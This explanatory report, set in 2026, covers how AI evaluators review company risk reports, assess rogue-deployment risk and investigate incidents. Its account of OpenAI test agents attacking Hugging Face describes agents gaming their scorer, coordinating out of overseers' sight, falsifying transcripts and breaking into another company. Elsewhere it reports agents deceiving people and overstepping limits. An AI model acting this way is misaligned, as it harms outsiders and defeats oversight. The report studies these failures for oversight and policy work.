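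After its incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It could resume most of its evaluation work by 1 October, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). With support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened its internet controls, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. Evaluators now have to justify internet access instead of getting it by default. AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm even if models behave unexpectedly.

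Poor containment can interrupt testing as well as endanger outsiders. The British government went without some of its most sensitive cyber tests for about two months. The new controls may also lower scores, so comparing results fairly with earlier ones would require rerunning an older model under the new conditions.

### Questions to ask before a test starts

In *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026), the Australian government gives advice to the leaders who authorise cyber tests of AI. It recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access, and it warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. An official or executive doesn't need to understand the network to ask useful questions about it:

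- What does this test need the internet for, and what would the result lose without it? "Realism" is too vague an answer. The evaluator should be able to name the sites or services the agent needs.
- Who has tried to reach the outside world from inside the test environment? In the Claude incidents, the prompt said there was no connection, and that was wrong. Someone should check before the runs begin and again after any change, and a developer that uses a vendor's environment should do its own check.
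- Has anyone solved the task by the intended route, in the exact configuration the model will get? An impossible task gives an agent a reason to look elsewhere.
- Do the instructions say which systems and people are off limits, and does any fictional target share a name with a real one?
- Who will be watching at the weekend, and can that person stop the test? The Claude runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each. The Australian guidance recommends rehearsing an emergency shutdown and giving agents short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke.
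- When did someone last review these precautions, and for which model? Approval given for a weaker model shouldn't carry over automatically.
- If the agent reaches a real person or company, who will tell them, and how soon? The evaluator, the developer and any vendor should settle this beforehand, along with who keeps the transcripts and who can investigate them.

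## Assessing a company's risk case, practices and incidents

About 95% of the agents involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face ran on an internal research model, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI never intended to release that model, so a rule requiring outside testing before every release would not have covered it.

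METR argued in January 2025 that testing models at release does not manage the risk adequately, because models can be dangerous before then. A developer's staff may use a new model for months to write code and run experiments on the company's own systems. Some models are never released. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, covers an unreleased "Model 2" as well as Mythos 5. The danger from such models depends partly on how the company uses and supervises them, so evaluators have begun to examine developers as well as models.

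### How METR reviews a risk report

The simplest way to examine a developer is to check its written argument that its models are safe enough. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presents such an argument for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety framework might later impose. It makes three main claims about Opus 4: the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations. The report then applies these claims to nine routes to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models.

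METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) begins by restating Anthropic's argument, so that readers can see which claims the conclusion depends on. For each claim, METR considers whether the evidence is clear and reasonably complete, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether METR agrees.

METR also grades the problems it finds. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion. A significant issue adds real doubt about a claim but doesn't overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue probably would. The published review lists nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones. An earlier draft listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and Anthropic fixed many of them by revising its report.

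With these grades, METR can reject one step of an argument without rejecting the whole. Anthropic had reasoned that Opus 4 would need complex planning to hide a bad motive and was too unreliable to do it. METR replied that a model might learn during training not to write such motives down, which takes no planning. METR therefore thought Anthropic was too confident that evaluation awareness hadn't distorted its alignment tests. It still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

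METR had both the full report and the public version, and Anthropic asked it to comment on the differences. METR considered what kind of material was missing, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were good, whether the cuts fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the cuts small and justified. The only cuts that mattered to its assessment concerned how much more capable Opus 4 and 4.1 were than the models before them. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told the public what kind of evidence it had used for this comparison.

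METR's judgement also depended on assumptions that the report didn't cover, so it sent Anthropic a list of them and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. One was that nobody had trained the model to do worse on the abilities in question. Another was that training had not penalised the model for writing about misbehaviour in its chain of thought.

Anthropic first answered that any training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This finding was probably the most valuable result of the review, because METR couldn't have discovered it by testing the model and Anthropic apparently didn't know it before METR asked.

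The checks on Anthropic's honesty were much more limited. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether their accounts matched. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into each model. A review like this can catch honest mistakes, but a company trying to mislead METR could probably have succeeded.

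### A sound conclusion with weak support

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. METR knew of some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more. It said its confidence came partly from the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

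That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it came too late to inform the decision to release the model. There would be no such evidence for a model that the company only used internally.

METR's next review, in May, was much more critical. It covered a section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, where Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with this conclusion but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

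Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few participants, overly coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. METR had found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

One miscounted answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher. Nineteen say no, and one leaves the question blank. Reporting 20 noes hides the possibility that the twentieth person thought the answer was yes. Even if the 19 who answered were a random sample, their unanimous no would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 15% of all staff thinking the model could do it. A bigger survey would narrow that range, but it wouldn't help if the staff all misjudged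 the model in the same way.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which focused on whether AI could fully automate research. AI could greatly speed up research before it replaced the researchers, and that could contribute to the same danger.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. It would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on what Anthropic presented. After reviewing Anthropic's planned changes to the report, METR still found, in its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

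Poor reasoning in a company's risk report matters even when the conclusion is right, because the report should warn readers when the conclusion changes. A small staff survey can't provide that warning if its results would have looked much the same for a safe model and a moderately dangerous one. The outside evidence that persuaded METR was partly a record of public use, which wouldn't exist for the next model when the company most needed it. METR's verdict did not extend to Mythos Preview, a newer and stronger model.

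### The August 2026 report

By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document. The company's best task-based tests of research ability had also saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the results to be very informative.

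METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report, with very different access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and it describes the review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only the report can judge whether its argument is coherent, but they have little chance of finding an error in the underlying facts, like the one about chain-of-thought training in 2025.

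For the section on automated research, METR had a private version of the report and a large amount of other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR thus doubted part of Anthropic's conclusion, whereas in May it had accepted the company's conclusion and faulted its evidence.

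The private version also let METR judge Anthropic's public claim that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

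"Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but few readers would guess from it that the figure was so close to 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR could make this criticism only because it had seen more than the public report.

### Assessing four companies at once

A reviewer of a company's risk report starts from the threats and evidence that the company chose. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR instead chose its own question and put it to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, explains that METR divided the question into what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the company's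 safeguards would stop them.

METR assessed the agents' abilities using six benchmarks, information from the companies, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. When progress was easy to check, the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

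METR put little weight on propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations when judging whether agents would attempt harm. It relied more on real incidents, including some that the companies had reported to it privately. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports 44 documented incidents. METR rated incidents by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user wanted and by what it had done to avoid detection. Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

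METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

This kind of assessment is more useful to a government than a verdict on one model, because it covers what the companies were running at the time, including models the public had never seen. METR also thinks a company assessment is easier to repeat at regular intervals. But the evidence on incidents depends on what companies noticed and chose to share, and a company that searches harder for misbehaviour may look worse. The headline findings also treat the four companies as a group, so they don't show whether one was doing much worse than the rest.

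### Research acceleration at Anthropic

METR now recommends that company assessments also examine how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. If AI helps build better AI, dangerous abilities could arrive before developers or governments have prepared for them. Testing a single model can't measure this speedup, because it is a rate of change that also depends on the company's staff and computing power.

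Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied Anthropic in its first attempt to measure how much a company's AI progress had sped up. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth over the previous year and a half.

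| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. All the figures concern well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work could be slower.

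METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, then by this estimate it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. AI would therefore be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, although factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

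The 80% figure is much less certain than the doubling. METR could measure the pace from scores, but it had to infer the cause from interviews and internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. For the Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, METR said that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it flagged in the text.

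Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is reasonable, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would worsen the problem METR was studying. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same unredacted material could check METR's interpretation without making the material public.

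Some of the coverage left out caveats. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but didn't mention that the finding was limited to well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further and wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI by itself, possibly less than a year away. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but its team could easily have missed one, since it spent 11 weeks at one company without unrestricted access to its systems or unreleased models.

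### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR published its warning about rogue deployments in May 2026. In July, hundreds of agents at OpenAI organised an attack on another company while nobody at OpenAI knew what they were doing. OpenAI had started the agents itself for a test, so this was not quite the scenario METR had described.

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Its designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some, usually ones with impossible tasks, discovered that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July.

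Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the answers to their tasks. They expected the scoring system to check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way, so they spent days on elaborate schemes to fool it instead of simply submitting the answers. OpenAI was not running any such check, and the agents could have had full marks at once.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of those schemes. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the following afternoon agents were running their own code on the company's servers, and about 700 eventually took part. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

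METR found that the agents seemed to care more about learning how the scorer worked than about stealing solutions, which was the motive OpenAI had given in July for the break-in. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so locking up the answers more securely would not have removed their main reason for attacking.

METR also found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was unethical and outside their task. They reasoned that it would help the group's research into cheating, and they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A test of a single agent would have shown none of this behaviour. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last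 one.

### What the investigators could see

OpenAI and METR agreed the terms of the inquiry on 29 July. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI twice invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data.

The investigators first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way may leave out agents that used the message board for other purposes. OpenAI later searched for any agent that had used the board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which duplicated the first set. To check whether these covered nearly all the agents on the board, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the relevant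 activity on the board. Other investigators could use the same check, which makes it much harder for a company to leave out inconvenient records unnoticed.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in free credits. Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and in one case it didn't make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that Sol lied, but admits that it might not have noticed. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small experiments as far as METR could tell.

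METR had published a proposal for investigations of this kind the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, and the inquiry fell well short of what METR had proposed.

| What METR's proposal calls for | What the August inquiry had |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol but not to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
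| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Tracing the behaviour to its causes in training | Outside the agreed scope |
| Finding out whether the agents would have done worse | Outside the agreed scope |
| Judging whether the planned fixes would work | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI also set the dates that the inquiry covered, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators therefore couldn't examine its agents' use of similar message boards in training, which had been going on since May, or the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. They gave a detailed and fairly reliable account of what happened at Hugging Face, but they couldn't say why OpenAI had ended up with models that behaved this way or whether it was likely to happen again. OpenAI published its own report on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms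 publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR had not seen that report in advance and did not check its claims.

### Should companies have to submit to an investigation?

METR praised OpenAI for being forthcoming and called the exercise an excellent precedent. It also disclosed that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgement calls during drafting and editing. METR stands by its conclusions, but an investigator who needs a company's goodwill for future inquiries has a reason to be lenient.

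A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticizes OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wants investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. If companies won't grant these voluntarily, the commenter says, legislators should consider requiring them for incidents above a set level of severity.

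The main advantage of a public body with such powers is that the company under investigation would no longer choose the questions. The body could follow the evidence past 13 July, or back into training. It could also compare incidents across companies, which matters because agents from Anthropic and OpenAI misbehaved in similar ways in several tests that summer. It could demand records that a company might not think to examine, such as the transcripts Anthropic missed in its first search for incidents.

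Compelling companies to cooperate also has drawbacks. Companies that expect an investigation to end in a fine or a lawsuit may record less and have lawyers check every answer. OpenAI gave METR access about two weeks after the attack ended, while still conducting its own inquiry, and OpenAI's researchers spoke freely. A government body might struggle to match that speed, or to hire people who can interpret thousands of hours of agent activity.

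Aviation offers a partial answer to the first problem. The NTSB investigates to find causes rather than to assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. An AI equivalent could work the same way and hire groups such as METR for their expertise. It would need compulsory powers only for serious incidents, so companies could keep inviting outsiders to examine lesser ones on agreed terms.

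In September, METR's president told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work.

A duty to preserve evidence would be a modest first step. On 6 July, two days before agents set up the main message board, OpenAI replaced the software store they had been misusing and erased the messages on an earlier board. OpenAI had a good reason, since it was fixing a security hole, but when METR arrived three weeks later, it could see only one transcript of the agents' activity from before the wipe.

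## What a result does and does not show

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated corporate network in 3 of its 10 attempts. That result concerns one version of the model on one network, with AISI's tools and a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. Using it to answer a minister's question, such as whether criminals could use the model to shut down a hospital, takes several inferences, and each needs its own evidence.

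### From a score to a statement about risk

Evaluators' published results can come from a different version of a model than the one released under the same name. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from an earlier checkpoint, a snapshot of the model during its development. The partners' version was stronger, and it took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it later. Before applying a score to a deployed model, readers need to know that evaluators tested the same version, or have some reason to think the differences don't matter.

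A test of one component doesn't show how well a whole safeguard works. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) described test attacks on the system that monitors the training of its models. Three days later, the company corrected the text because the testers had attacked only one key component. Another part of the system may catch what a flawed component misses, and a strong component can't make up for a gap elsewhere.

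It is hard to infer the risk of real harm from test results. Evaluators can't watch an amateur build a biological weapon, so they use safer substitutes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of testing whether a model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. A substitute is useful only if people or models that do well on it are also more able to cause the harm. Evidence for that link can come from experts who know which steps are difficult, from experiments in which people do the physical work, and from records of real use.

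Results also go out of date. Six months later, users may get more from the same model because someone has written a better harness or connected it to specialised software. Evaluators can give some idea of how much further performance could improve by reporting how the score changes as they add tools and tokens.

Finally, tests of one model are weak evidence about a company's whole use of AI. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, depended on hundreds of agents working together. For its risk update, Anthropic considered how people use the model, its experience with earlier models and its monitoring of training, besides test results. Someone judging the whole company would also need to know what its other models are doing and whether anyone could stop them.

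### Success, failure and lower bounds

A single success proves that a model can do a task under the conditions of the test, provided evaluators have ruled out cheating and leaked answers. They need more runs to estimate how reliably the model can do it.

A model may fail a test only because the evaluators didn't find a way to bring out the ability, so its best result so far is a lower bound on what it can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists the inability to establish upper bounds among the fundamental limits of evaluations.

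A failed test may not show the limit of a model's abilities. AISI's second cyber range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary IT sections of the network. About a month later, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

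### What sixty failures allow

Repeated failures can help put an upper limit on a model's success rate. Suppose a model fails a task in all 60 independent runs. If its true success rate were 5%, each run would have a 95% chance of failing, and the chance of all 60 failing would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. That is just low enough to reject a 5% success rate at the usual 95% confidence level. The 60 failures are therefore good evidence against rates above about 5%, but they don't rule out any lower rate, including zero.

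By the rule of three, if n independent runs produce no successes, the highest success rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is about 3/n. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

An attacker who can retry an attack with a 5% success rate has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰). If an evaluator sees no successes in 300 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence), which would give the attacker an 18% chance over 20 attempts. With no successes in 3,000 runs, the upper limit on the rate drops to about 0.1%, and the attacker's chance at that rate would be 2%.

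The expected cost per success also matters. At $50 a try and a 2% success rate, it averages $2,500, but an attacker who wanted a 95% chance of at least one success would have to budget for 149 tries, or $7,450. In a real attack, failed tries may also alert the target, and that risk can deter an attacker more than the money.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from Anthropic. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD during a run that cost under $50. But the researchers couldn't have known in advance which run would work, and they made about a thousand, for just under $20,000 in total. They also found several dozen other problems, so the average cost was a few hundred dollars per finding, though the findings varied in seriousness.

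All these calculations assume independent runs. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one based on the last answer, has run only one trial. Repeated attempts at the same task are not fully independent either. If the 60 runs were 12 tasks with five attempts each, and the correlation between attempts at the same task were 0.5, they would provide only as much information as about 20 independent runs. The highest rate compatible with the result would then be roughly 14% instead of 5%.

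Developers also count attempts in different ways. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares an OpenAI result for repeated runs of one task with an Anthropic result that counts tasks, each with 30 attempts. Google's Gemini tests allowed 5 to 30 attempts, depending on difficulty. A "0%" can therefore mean different things, and if the developer doesn't report the number of attempts, it may not mean that there were no successes.

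Rare harms are harder to rule out. Kaur calculates that ruling out, at 95% confidence, a harm that occurs once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials in which it never occurs. The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's review has 2,100 trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that several widely cited negative findings came from too few trials to support the policy claims based on them.

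More trials won't help if the test would miss the ability anyway. Kaur proposes a positive control, which means running the same test on a model known to have the ability. Suppose the test is positive for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A negative result then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If the test is instead positive for 85% of safe models, a negative result divides the odds by only 1.5. Kaur finds that developers often build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability in them.

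### Mythos Preview on an undefended network

In AISI's April evaluation, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Three of the ten attempts completed all 32 steps, so the seven that failed must have averaged about 18, which is still a long way into the network.

AISI judged from this that Mythos Preview is at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone has given it a way in. AISI said "at least" because the result is a lower bound, and it limited the claim to the conditions of the test. The simulated network had no defenders and imposed no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms, so AISI couldn't be sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

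The result is a good reason for a hospital to worry if its network is small, out of date and unmonitored. It is much weaker evidence about a hospital with a competent security team. The test doesn't measure how many hospitals are in each position, so the government would also need a survey of hospital security.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks. This shows that the model can find flaws in real software as well as in artificial exercises. But finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and these users were trying to fix the software, usually with far better access to it than a criminal would have.

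### How to read the trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks.

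The trial can't establish that AI didn't help. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. Only nine people finished the core tasks, which is too few for a precise ratio. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but with rates as low as those they found, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

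The result is more informative in percentage points. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. Biology experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. The trial is strong evidence against that 15-point gain, but it doesn't rule out the predicted ratio of 2.25 between the two rates. Doubling a small success rate could still matter a great deal if thousands of people were trying to make a virus.

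Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate deserves less weight than the planned analysis because the researchers added the pooled analysis after the trial to cope with the low completion rates. The results probably mean that mid-2025 models helped these novices somewhat with individual steps, and that the trial was too small to show whether they helped anyone finish.

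Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image to the model, and more skilled users might have got better help. The trial also didn't test experts, or specialised biology tools that came out later. In reflections published by METR (2026), one of the trial's authors says the trial directly addresses only one threat and may underestimate or overestimate AI's real effect.

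A second experiment, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found a much larger effect in work done on a computer, where access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. This is consistent with the result of the laboratory trial, because a model can explain a procedure to someone who still can't keep cells alive. Both groups in that trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

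### Inability arguments and safety margins

For years, the usual argument for releasing a model was that it wasn't capable enough to do serious damage. Researchers call this an inability argument, and Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* calls it "safety-through-incompetence".

AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, from 2024, sets out the steps for arguing that a model lacks the ability to add to cyber risk. The developer first lists the ways the model could add to the risk, each with an attacker, a method and a target. It concentrates on the easiest ones, because a model that can't manage those probably can't manage the harder ones either. Next it chooses test tasks to stand in for each, and supports the choice with expert judgment or experiments. Finally it runs the tests and explains why they would have revealed the ability if the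 model had it. Writing out these steps makes the argument easier to challenge, because a critic can accept the scores and still dispute the choice of tasks.

An argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability is strongest when the model fails the test by a wide margin. Near a threshold, small doubts about the tasks, the elicitation or the threshold itself could change the conclusion, and AISI says confidence should fall accordingly. A saturated test can't support such an argument at all, and this has happened in biology. METR notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, so companies can no longer rule out danger by pointing to low scores. A laboratory trial can provide some of the missing evidence, but developers released four new frontier models in the time it took to run one such trial.

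Developers therefore need a margin for what may happen before the next test. According to Google DeepMind, they set it either in months or in "effective compute", a measure of training effort. Suppose a developer tests every six months and requires stronger safeguards once a model can reliably complete cyber tasks that take an expert eight hours. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. At that pace it would grow by a factor of 1.7 between tests, so the developer would have to act once a model reached about 4.8 hours. By February 2026 AISI's estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months. Task length would then grow by a factor of 2.4 between tests, and the developer would have to act at about 3.3 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded both trends.

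Even 3.3 hours could be too late if the evaluators used a small token budget. AISI's estimates for the best models are about seven times higher with its larger budget than with its smaller one, a difference greater than the margin in this example. A developer should estimate how much its tests understate the model's ability and add that to the allowance for progress.

### What the Kimi K3 comparison supports

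In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the best American models. On The Last Ones it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model. On a test called ExploitBench, it did not turn a known flaw into full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

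Chance can't plausibly explain that gap. By the rule of three, a model that succeeds at none of 41 tasks could plausibly have a true success rate of up to about 7%, far below the other models' 49%. The ranking is therefore well supported for this kind of work, but less certain for hacking in general, because all 41 flaws are in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run, so its overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench, while the other models' scores come from a wider range of tasks. AISI planned to test it on the same basis as other open-weight models once Moonshot released the weights.

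A model can perform worse than the leading models and still be dangerous. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks under the same conditions as Mythos Preview. If its true success rate were 10%, an attacker would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

The institutes also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. An ordinary criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights, so people can now run the model on their own computers, where Moonshot can't cut off their access.

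### Two opposite mistakes

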